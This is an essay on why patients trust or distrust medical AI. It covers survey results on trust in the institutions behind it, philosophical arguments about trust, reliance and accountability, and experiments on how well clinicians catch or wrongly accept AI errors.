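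People trust technology companies less, even when the companies work with the NHS. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, about 50% of people supported NHS partnerships with universities and 35% supported those with technology companies. In one well-known controversy over such a partnership, the Royal Free, a group of NHS hospitals in London, shared identifiable data on 1.6 million patients with the AI company Google DeepMind to improve an app for detecting kidney injury. *Artificial intelligence for good health*, a review of the ethics literature, reports objections that patients had not given adequate consent and that the company received more data than it needed. A hospital's reputation may help a company's product gain acceptance, but the company's conduct can also damage that reputation.

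The Australian breast-screening experiment by Pearce and colleagues provides stronger evidence on ownership than any of these surveys. Respondents were willing to wait weeks longer for a publicly owned algorithm.

Americans are especially reluctant to let AI decide insurance claims. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 3,488 US adults about eight uses of AI. For claims decisions, 46% wanted no AI involvement and only 5% were open to AI making them alone, while 12% wanted no AI in translation for patients. An insurer can gain financially from refusing a claim, which is a reason to distrust its software. But claims decisions and translation differ in many ways besides who does them, and people were also wary of AI making diagnoses. To isolate distrust of insurers, researchers would have to ask about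 the same decision made by an insurer and by a hospital.

Comparing countries is harder still. Understanding Patient Data reports that 83% of British adults trust the NHS to use their data responsibly, while only about a third of the Americans surveyed by Nong and Platt trusted their health system to use AI responsibly, but the gap means little because one question was about data and the other about AI. The reservations about AI in countries with well-trusted health systems are more informative. In the Singapore survey by Toh and colleagues, 83% of respondents had some or a lot of trust in the healthcare system, but 51% had some or a lot of fear that AI would unintentionally harm people. *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes* cites a British survey of more than 7,200 people, most of whom would not support AI in diagnosis unless NHS staff checked the results.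 Individual patients can also trust institutions and have reservations about AI. Of the Belgian men with prostate cancer surveyed by Koshmanova and colleagues, 86.2% trusted health institutions, but fewer than half were willing to have AI used in their diagnosis.

### Patients whom institutions have treated badly

If patients trust AI because they trust the institution behind it, patients whom institutions have treated badly will start with less trust in AI. Nong and Platt's result on discrimination fits this prediction. An odds ratio of 0.66 means that if 40% of patients with no experience of discrimination trusted their system to use AI responsibly, about 31% of otherwise similar patients who had experienced it would. The full gap is probably larger, because this comparison holds general trust in the system constant, and discrimination presumably lowers that trust too.

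A more accurate algorithm may do little to close the gap. A woman whose doctors have dismissed her pain could accept that a tool reads scans well but doubt that the hospital will act on her result, or that anyone would notice if the tool made more mistakes with patients like her. She would also usually have to trust the hospital's account of the tool's accuracy. Performance mattered a lot in most choice experiments, but respondents learned about it from researchers with whom they had no bad history. Researchers could test how much such a history matters by having hospitals give the same accuracy figures to patients with and without experience of discrimination.

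Poorer people in Britain are more wary of AI in health care. According to Healthcare Management, a trade publication, 39% of people in the lowest socioeconomic group were unwilling to let any of their health data be used to develop AI, compared with 16% in the highest. The Health Foundation surveyed 8,000 members of the public in 2025 for *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), and 55% said technology improves the quality of care. Digital Health's *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study* (2026) reports that the share was 40% in households where the main earner was unemployed or in casual work.

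In the United States, the differences may be growing. Yam and colleagues found that the overall share of Americans who expect AI to worsen patients' health had barely changed since 2022, but it had risen by 11 percentage points among Hispanic adults and 12 among Black adults. Black respondents to the diabetes-prevention survey were also less comfortable than others with physicians using AI. Neither result shows that bad treatment is the reason. Pessimism also rose among adults under 30, from 29% to 45%, and general worries about AI could explain much of that increase.

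Ethnic group is a poor substitute for asking people how institutions have treated them. In Nong and Platt's survey, Black respondents were somewhat more likely than white respondents to trust their health system to prevent harm from AI (odds ratio 1.37), after adjusting for general trust, discrimination and other characteristics. Asian Americans are more open to medical AI than other Americans, but Asian respondents in the British diabetes survey viewed it less positively than white respondents.

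The question a survey asks also matters, as the findings on income show. Pew found that 55% of upper-income Americans expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income Americans. But people in Nong and Platt's survey with household incomes above $75,000 were less likely than others to trust their health system to use AI responsibly (an odds ratio of 0.71). Part of the difference between the surveys may come from Nong and Platt's adjustments for other characteristics. People can also expect AI to improve health without trusting their health system to use it responsibly.

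### Why a national certificate might reassure patients more than a local one

In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification each influenced people's choices more than certification by the local hospital did. Yet only local testing can confirm that an AI works in a particular hospital, because an AI trained on data from one group of patients may make more mistakes with another group, or with images from a different scanner.

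Reputation is probably part of the explanation, as most Americans have heard of the Mayo Clinic and may suspect that their local hospital has fewer experts to test an AI. The local hospital would also be certifying a product it had chosen itself, so an outside body's certificate may seem more independent. A national regulator can punish companies, which gives its approval more weight as structural assurance.

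Respondents may not have realised what local testing is for. The training data mattered about as much to them as FDA approval, which suggests that they cared whether the AI suited patients like them, but a certificate from "the local hospital" doesn't make clear that anyone checked this. Health professionals are more likely to know why local testing matters. Those interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said their trust depended partly on whether an AI had been validated locally.

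If trust in a hospital carries over to its AI, patients who trust their hospital should value its certificate more than patients who don't. A local certificate might have no value to someone who has had bad experiences there. Average effects hide this difference, but an experiment could test for it by measuring people's trust in their own hospital before they choose.

### Is low trust a mistake?

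Knowles and Richards argue that the public has good reason not to trust AI until regulation makes the organisations that use it accountable, whereas researchers and hospitals often treat low trust as an obstacle to its use. Customers who distrust a product can normally refuse to buy it, which pushes the company to improve. Patients' distrust doesn't have this effect because they seldom choose the AI that a hospital or insurer uses. Pew found that 53% of American adults feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their health care (Gleeson, 2026).

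Patients are also right to consider an institution's motives. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* warns that health systems may use AI to cut costs or raise revenue at patients' expense. It describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealthcare by the families of two elderly patients who died. The families allege that the company used an AI tool with a 90% error rate to deny necessary care, and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If the allegations are true, customers who distrusted the company's AI were right, even if they knew nothing about the algorithm.

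Some institutions deserve low trust, but that doesn't mean patients' low trust is justified in general. Nong and Platt didn't examine how any respondent's health system used AI, so their survey can't show whether the 65.8% of respondents who reported low trust were too many or too few. If patients' judgements were well founded, trust would be higher at hospitals that test their tools carefully and correct their mistakes. Patients seldom have the information to tell these hospitals from others, so many may distrust a careful hospital because of another hospital's mistakes.

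Misplaced distrust can harm patients. Someone who avoids screening because an AI helps read the scans may be left with an undiagnosed cancer that the AI would have found, and the patients with the most reason for distrust would then benefit least. But raising their trust without changing how institutions behave could leave them worse off, by leading them to rely on hospitals or insurers that don't deserve their trust.

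## Can an algorithm be trusted, or only the people who answer for it?

Many philosophers argue that patients can rely on medical AI but can't trust it, because we can trust only someone who could betray us. On this view, people who say they trust a hospital's AI either expect the software to work or trust the people and institutions behind it. The argument works fairly well if "trust" has the strict meaning these philosophers give it. But patients also can't check the software themselves, which gives them a more practical reason to look for someone accountable, whatever "trust" means.

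### The argument from betrayal

The philosophical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust differs from reliance because someone who fails your trust may have betrayed you, whereas a thing you merely relied on can only disappoint you.
2. Only someone with a commitment to you, or an attitude such as goodwill towards you, can betray you.
3. Software has no commitments and no attitudes towards anyone.
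4. Patients can therefore rely on medical AI but can't trust it.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) shows that we can rely on a person without trusting them. A burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine every Monday has no grievance if she stays home with a cold. A patient in pain would have a grievance if his GP of 15 years ignored him.

Philosophers disagree about what makes the GP capable of betrayal. Baier argued in 1986, in a passage Hatherley quotes, that we trust people when we rely on their good will "as distinct from their dependable habits". Karen Jones adds that we expect them to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. For Russell Hardin, we must believe that they take our interests into account because the interests are ours. Katherine Hawley's account requires only a commitment, so a bored doctor who feels nothing for Brendan could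 still betray him by neglecting her duties.

Software seems to fail all these tests. Hatherley argues that AI has no motives, and that nobody would sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion in 2020. As Nickel (2022) explains in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, Ryan also thinks talk of trusting AI does harm, because it lets the people who develop and install the software disown responsibility for it.

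The argument doesn't yet show that patients can trust a hospital, since Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions aside. A hospital, like an algorithm, has no feelings, so if trust requires goodwill, patients may be able to trust the hospital's staff but not the hospital itself. On Hawley's account, trust requires only a commitment, and patients can trust the hospital too because it takes on duties and can break them. Anyone who thinks patients accept AI because they trust an institution therefore has a reason to prefer Hawley's account.

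Patients seem to treat hospitals as capable of responsibility. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) cites a survey by Fransen and colleagues in which men having prostate scans held hospitals responsible first, then radiologists, then developers.

### Does trust always involve possible betrayal?

Ordinary English doesn't draw a sharp line between trust and reliance, so someone who says "I trust this scanner" isn't misusing the word. *Keep Trusting* points out that people can say they trust their scales or rely on their cardiologist, which makes it hard to separate the two by asking what sounds natural.

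Still, the two attitudes differ, whatever we call them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Holton's view that it is fitting to feel grateful when someone honours our trust and betrayed when they don't. A patient may feel grateful to a surgeon, but not to the scalpel in the same sense.

What counts as betrayal is less clear. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) interprets Baier as saying that betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm. That seems too narrow for medicine. A doctor who approves Camila's summary without reading it intends no harm but has still failed in a duty to her. Software can't betray anyone, either by intending harm or by failing in a duty.

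The philosopher Andrea Ferrario and colleagues drop the link with betrayal and offer a less demanding definition, in which trusting an AI means relying on it while doing little to monitor it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, call this "trust as anti-monitoring". By this definition, a radiologist comes to trust a new tool if she checks every output for six months, learns what kinds of mistakes it makes, and then stops checking so closely.

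Hanhart and Zohar accept the thinner definition, which gives "trust in AI" a clear meaning, and conclude from it that clinicians should usually avoid trusting an AI's output for an individual patient. Checking the output makes it safe to rely on, so a clinician who stops checking loses that protection. They suggest that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, begins at this point.

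It also fits patients less well than clinicians. The radiologist first checked the software and could later check it less, whereas most patients never monitored it at all. Some accept its result because they believe it needs no checking, and others because they have no alternative. Nickel argues that handing over a decision only because there is no other good option isn't trust.

### Could software have commitments after all?

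Some philosophers hold that trust involves more than reliance, but question whether software lacks what trust requires. In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues argue that an AI carries the intentions of the people who made it, and that we should judge it by those intentions as well as by its reliability and competence. This usefully corrects the idea that only accuracy matters. If an insurer built a tool that was very reliable at finding excuses to refuse claims, patients would be right to distrust it, though the hostile intention and the blame would belong to the insurer.

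A bolder reply extends Hawley's account to artefacts. On this view, an AI's function sets standards that it ought to meet, and the AI is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet them. *Honesty and Its Limits* questions whether a tool can have commitments or obligations in this way. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has failed to do what it ought to do, but the householder's grievance is with the manufacturer or the landlord. A tool can fail in this sense without being answerable to anyone.

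Nickel uses the same sense of "ought" without claiming that the software has obligations. On his account, a clinician trusts an AI when she lets it settle a question she would otherwise settle herself, such as which patients are likely to need readmission. She does this because she predicts that it will do the job well and thinks that it ought to, given its purpose. The AI is then "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation", which falls on the people who designed and installed it.

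The clinician has probably never met these people. Nickel compares her to someone in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. He leaves open whether trust in AI is anything more than someone's trust in people they have never met. His account has had some influence. The international experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed on a similar minimal definition, in which trusting an AI means giving it discretionary power over a specific task.

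Nickel's account is the most useful of these replies because it allows clinicians to speak of trusting AI without hiding who is responsible. But it leaves most of the original argument intact, since when the AI fails, those affected still have a complaint only against people. It also concerns clinicians' trust, and the obligation it describes is owed to the clinician who hands over the decision. Patients are usually one step further from the AI, and *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes their question as whether to trust their doctor's reliance on it.

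Alvarado defends a narrower view in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*. He argues that AI is a technology for producing information, so it merits at most "epistemic trust", which is trust in something purely as a source of information. People can have this kind of trust without believing that the software cares about them. He leaves open whether any AI deserves even this much trust.

This seems right for a tool that measures a tumour, but many medical outputs depend on a judgement about which mistakes are worse. The makers of a cancer-detection tool must decide how suspicious a scan has to look before the tool flags it. A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. Two tools that are equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue could produce quite different results for patients if their makers chose different thresholds. A patient who asks whether the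 threshold suits her is therefore asking about the judgement of the people who set it.

None of these replies shows that software itself could betray a patient, so the original conclusion still holds for trust in the strict sense. But patients who tell a researcher that they trust an AI aren't necessarily confused. They may mean "trust" in one of the thinner senses, or "the AI" as shorthand for everyone involved in it.

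### Would AI leave patients with less trust in their doctors?

Hatherley worries more about doctors than about software. If AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Patients would then rely on something they can't trust to make the most important decisions, and their relationships with their doctors would become shallower.

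The worry that AI will undermine patients' trust in doctors seems overstated as long as doctors still have choices to make. Doctors already defer to blood tests, and patients still trust them to order the right test, notice when a result makes no sense and act on it. Hatherley agrees that simple instruments such as thermometers barely affect trust, but thinks AI could take over much more of the doctor's judgement. Nickel replies that this would happen task by task, and that doctors would probably keep other roles, such as managing a patient's care.

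The German eye-clinic experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues give both sides some support. People trusted the doctor less when the AI suggested a diagnosis, as Hatherley would expect. But most of that loss of trust disappeared when the doctor gave an opinion first, even though the AI contributed just as much.

### Reliance backed by penalties

In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) accept the distinction between trust and reliance and argue that health policy should aim for reliance first. Trust makes people vulnerable, they say, so governments shouldn't ask the public to trust technology companies that have given little evidence of deserving it. They cite care.data, an English scheme to reuse GP records for research and other purposes. It was withdrawn after the public worried about privacy and commercial use. Kerasidou and colleagues think the lesson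 is that nobody took the public's reasons for distrust seriously, whereas commentators often treat the scheme as a lesson in the harm done by losing public trust.

They propose enforceable laws that make companies behave predictably to avoid losses and penalties. Trust might follow if the companies come to deserve it. Experts at a 2025 workshop, described in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, similarly saw a need for clear duties, liability and real consequences for violations.

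This proposal complicates the claim that patients trust AI because an accountable institution stands behind it. Baier's account doesn't count reliance on someone's "dependably exhibited fear" as trust. If a patient has confidence in a hospital only because a regulator would fine it for using a bad tool, she is relying on the hospital's fear of the fine. Some of the support for clear responsibility in surveys may therefore reflect a wish for good incentives. The institution would still make the AI acceptable to these patients, but they wouldn't trust the institution in Baier's sense.

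However, penalties alone can't ensure that doctors are careful. No regulator watches a tired doctor skim the last AI-written summary of the day, and Camila may never discover that the summary left out a change of medicine. A patient then depends on the doctor being conscientious when nobody is looking, which is much closer to trust than relying on penalties is.

### The argument from ignorance

Patients have practical reasons to want someone accountable involved. They can't inspect the model, rarely learn how often it is wrong, and could easily misread the error rates if they saw them.

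The eye-screening system IDx-DR shows how hard accuracy figures are for patients to use. Hanhart and Zohar report that in its main trial it correctly flagged 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. If those rates hold everywhere, then in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, about 1 in 65 of those the system clears will have it. In a clinic where 30% have it, the figure is about 1 in 18. To interpret an all-clear, a patient would need to know how common the disease is at her clinic and whether the system works as well on people like her as it did in the trial.

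A patient can more easily find out whether somebody answers for an AI's result than whether the AI works. Someone who can check the AI, and who will suffer if it is wrong, has the means and a motive to keep a bad tool away from patients, so their willingness to use it is some evidence that it works. This argument rests on the patient's ignorance of the tool, and it would hold even if software could be trusted in the fullest sense.

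Experts depend on each other in much the same way. Hanhart and Zohar draw on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that people can't verify most of what they know, so they depend on the character of experts and on a professional community that punishes incompetence. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI creates a gap in this arrangement because scientists now depend on systems that they can't fully examine and that nobody can hold accountable as they would a colleague.

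The argument works only if the accountable person can really check the AI, and the doctor often can't. Hanhart and Zohar note that when IDx-DR refers a patient, the clinician has an image and a result but no way to check the result against the image. A doctor can check an AI-written summary of a conversation with a patient much better, because she was there.

Doctors are also badly placed to notice errors that fall mostly on one group of patients. An independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. A doctor who saw a few of these patients might have thought each miss was bad luck, but someone counting results across a whole hospital could see the pattern. For many kinds of AI, patients who know little about the tools therefore have more reason to rely on a hospital that monitors them, or on a regulator that requires it to, than on the individual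 doctor most say they want.

### Drugs and surgeons

Patients already depend on many things they can't check, including some that nobody can fully explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors used both drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. London concludes that an AI's accuracy compared with the alternatives matters more than whether anyone can explain its output.

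Starke and Ienca's review, *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a related proposal by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who hold that doctors can have good grounds to trust an opaque AI if it is supported by verification and validation methods, robustness tests, its record in use, and expert knowledge. A patient could assess hardly any of this herself, but she could reasonably depend on someone who had assessed it.

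London's point is a good reply to people who demand that every medical AI be explainable, but it doesn't remove the case for accountability. Someone who takes lithium depends on researchers who ran trials, a regulator who reviewed them, a manufacturer with legal duties and a doctor who monitors the drug's level in the blood. Hanhart and Zohar add that a prescriber needn't know how a factory makes a drug but must know when to use it and what harm it can do. They think doctors should know the same things about an algorithm, including whom the developers tested it on and where it tends to fail.

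Local testing also matters more for AI than for drugs, because an AI's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next. Patients respond differently to the same tablet, but it contains the same substance in every hospital.

Trusting an algorithm is like trusting a surgeon in some ways. Most patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, and the surgeon may be unable to explain it fully. But a patient can ask the surgeon questions, and the surgeon can lose a licence or a reputation. A surgeon's mistakes also affect only that surgeon's patients, while a faulty model can fail the same group of people in every hospital that uses it.

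Software is much easier to test than a surgeon. Researchers can run a model on 10,000 stored scans and compare its answers with what later happened to the patients, but they can't test a surgeon's operations this way. In principle, patients could have better evidence about an AI than about their surgeon, though they would still depend on someone to run the test honestly and publish the result.

### When the accountable person makes results worse

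If accountability matters only as a sign of reliability, patients should disregard it when the less accountable option is more reliable. In a made-up example, an AI working alone misses 5 of every 100 cancers. Doctors who review its output wrongly dismiss some of its warnings, so together they miss 8. A patient who insists on review has a doctor who answers for the result, but also a higher chance of a missed cancer.

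Review by a doctor could make an AI's results worse. Hanhart and Zohar describe a trial in which physicians reasoned no better with a language model than without it, while the model alone outperformed them all. The physicians had limited time and practice with the model, so the trial doesn't show that doctors generally make AI results worse. How often review helps has to be measured, and it probably differs from task to task.

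Penalties can also mislead. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer, but not over an unnecessary biopsy, has a reason to order too many biopsies. People who face penalties when the AI is wrong want to avoid the mistakes they will be blamed for, which aren't always the ones that matter most to the patient.

The objection is strong, but a patient who gives up the proxy needs a replacement. The obvious one is a published error rate, which often comes from a company with a product to sell. A patient who relies on that figure has good reason to want the company or an independent tester to answer for it if it is false. She still depends on accountability, but now from whoever measured the AI rather than from the person who reviewed her scan.

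Accountability also has value that doesn't depend on preventing errors. A patient whom an AI has harmed may want an explanation, an apology, compensation and some assurance that the hospital has fixed the fault, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than any doctor. This may partly explain why most of the hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues wanted physicians to have the final say over an equally accurate AI.

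These replies are a much stronger case for accountability than for clinician review. A hospital or manufacturer could answer for an AI whose individual outputs no clinician checks, much as a railway company answers for its automatic signals. If good evidence showed that review made a particular tool's results worse, patients would have a reason to give up the review, but not to give up having someone who must answer for mistakes.

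### O'Neill on trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and to give people evidence that helps them decide whom to trust and for what. She objects to simply trying to increase trust, because more trust in people who don't deserve it does harm. Kerasidou and colleagues cite her argument that practices such as confidentiality and consent presuppose trust and so can't create it. They apply this to the ethics codes that technology companies publish, which will mainly reassure people who already trust the company.

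O'Neill's advice implies that a hospital whose patients report low trust in its AI should find out whether the AI deserves more trust before trying to reassure them. Nickel borrows the phrase "intelligent trust" from a book that O'Neill wrote with Neil Manson, and proposes four questions for clinicians. They should ask what question they are letting the AI settle, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether they know those reasons, and whether the AI's authority has proper limits. Most patients couldn't answer these questions, but they could ask whether anyone at the hospital has answered them.

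Patients need evidence they can use. A short statement of how many cancers the AI missed last year, checked by an outside body, would help many more of them than a long technical report on the model's validation. The philosopher Karoline Reinhardt, whom Alonso and colleagues quote, suggests that we may need "institutionalized forms of distrust" more than trust in AI. An auditor paid to look for a tool's failures is one example. Publishing the auditor's findings might make some patients more wary of the tool, which by O'Neill's standard would be an improvement if they had been trusting it too much.

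## Does clinician review catch the AI's errors?

Clinicians catch some of an AI's errors and miss many others. In several recent experiments, doctors did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was right. In breast screening, however, a large Swedish trial found that doctors using AI detected more cancers than doctors working without it, and with fewer readings.

Whether review lowers the error rate overall also depends on how often reviewers overrule an AI that was right. Suppose that an AI is wrong in a share *a* of cases, and that a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs but spoils a share *d* of its right ones. The share of wrong results after review is *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*d*, so review helps only if *ac* is larger than (1 − *a*)*d*. In a made-up example, a doctor corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases,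 review lowers the error rate to 3.9%. If a better AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same doctor raises the error rate to about 2.8%. (This counts all mistakes equally, although a missed cancer usually matters more than an unnecessary scan.)

### What effective review needs

Checking AI drafts takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half checking notes. Errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies to patients can also leave doctors with more editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In real clinics, few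 clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed edits, and the time savings were inconsistent.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI, such as a doctor's own memory of the conversation the software summarised. *For the record* notes that omissions are especially hard to spot even then, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to the software when checking is even harder.

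A reviewer must be skilled enough to recognise a wrong answer and free to reject it. A junior doctor may be formally allowed to override the software but reluctant to explain her decision to a senior colleague.

Finally, errors have to be frequent enough to keep the reviewer attentive. Someone who has approved 200 correct summaries in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. In the formula above, *c* may therefore fall as *a* falls, which would make review least effective for the best tools. Researchers have hardly tested this, because they usually insert errors in a quarter to a half of the cases, and doctors may well be less alert to an error that appears once a month.

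### How often doctors accept wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

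In a newer experiment, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) written reports of 15 invented breast cases (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). Each report came with an AI estimate of the chance of cancer, which was deliberately wrong in about half the cases each resident saw. The table shows how often Dratsch's radiologists rated mammograms correctly and how often the residents recommended the right next step.

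| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Atman: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Atman: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents did worst when the AI underestimated the risk in a case of cancer. They then recommended the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the AI's estimate was right.

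Experience helped in both experiments, but the advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so a trained reader could see that they didn't fit. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the images themselves, after receiving ten correct suggestions in a row. The newer experiment also had only ten residents in each group, so its result needs repeating.

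*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at an American health system, 79% of whom agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. But knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

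Doctors who received AI recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

Neither this trial nor the experiment with residents included doctors who worked without AI, so they can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below what they achieved on their own.

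Doctors can also make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listened to consultations and suggested diagnoses as they went on (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with AI-voiced patients. The assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if not.

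The 17-point difference may be due to chance, and Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, was involved in the research. The 38.8% is interesting even if the difference is due to chance. The cases were deliberately hard, and hard cases mislead both doctors and software. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake can't catch it by reading more carefully. The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it, though the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up.

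Some evidence of overreliance is weaker than it looks. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to rank answers from three AI models to 315 exam-style cases. One model was an agent that could search guidelines, use calculators and examine images before answering. The physicians ranked the agent's answer first in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong, which Yan and colleagues count as overreliance.

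However, random ranking would have put the agent first a third of the time, and the physicians had to rank some answer first even if all three were wrong. When the agent was right, they ranked it first in about 95% of cases, so they were quite good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The study measured which answer they preferred, and they might have checked that answer before using it on a patient.

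### Do explanations help the reviewer?

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and the others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning.

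Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without it. Seeing only its top diagnosis, or a list of possible diagnoses, made no statistically significant difference. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the top diagnosis and about 30% for those who saw the reasoning. This is surprising, since doctors make such lists to keep an open mind, but perhaps a list makes it look as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

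Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning didn't make the radiologists clearly better at rejecting its wrong answers than seeing only its diagnosis did. Some of the reasoning's benefit may come from GPT-4 being more accurate, since it was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

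### Overruling the AI when it is right

Doctors can also trust the AI too little. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. If they acted on this, the tool would almost never change a diagnosis. They had some reason to doubt it, since only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

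Doctors can become much less likely to reject an AI's findings as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Patients' death rates didn't change.

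The fall in the rejection rate might mean that radiologists learned when the AI was reliable, or that they checked the scans less carefully. The second explanation is plausible because the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the same period. The rejection rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't show whether the radiologist or the AI was correct. There is some evidence that radiologists were often wrong to overrule the AI. When they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both the AI and the radiologist found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. But treatment may have dissolved some clots by then, and not every patient had another scan.

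Individual radiologists also differed, with some rejecting half of the clots that the AI flagged and others accepting nearly all of them. "A radiologist checks every scan" can therefore describe very different levels of scrutiny within one hospital system.

### AI alone, doctors alone and both together

In written diagnostic cases, AI clearly helps doctors, but it isn't clear that doctors improve on the AI's answers. The 2024 trial that Hanhart and Zohar discuss included 50 American physicians. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

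Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) suspected that the way physicians used the model was to blame. For *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they used the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, and point out where the two disagreed. Seventy American physicians took part, with these average scores:

| Who made the diagnosis | Score |
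|---|---|
| Physicians with the usual reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

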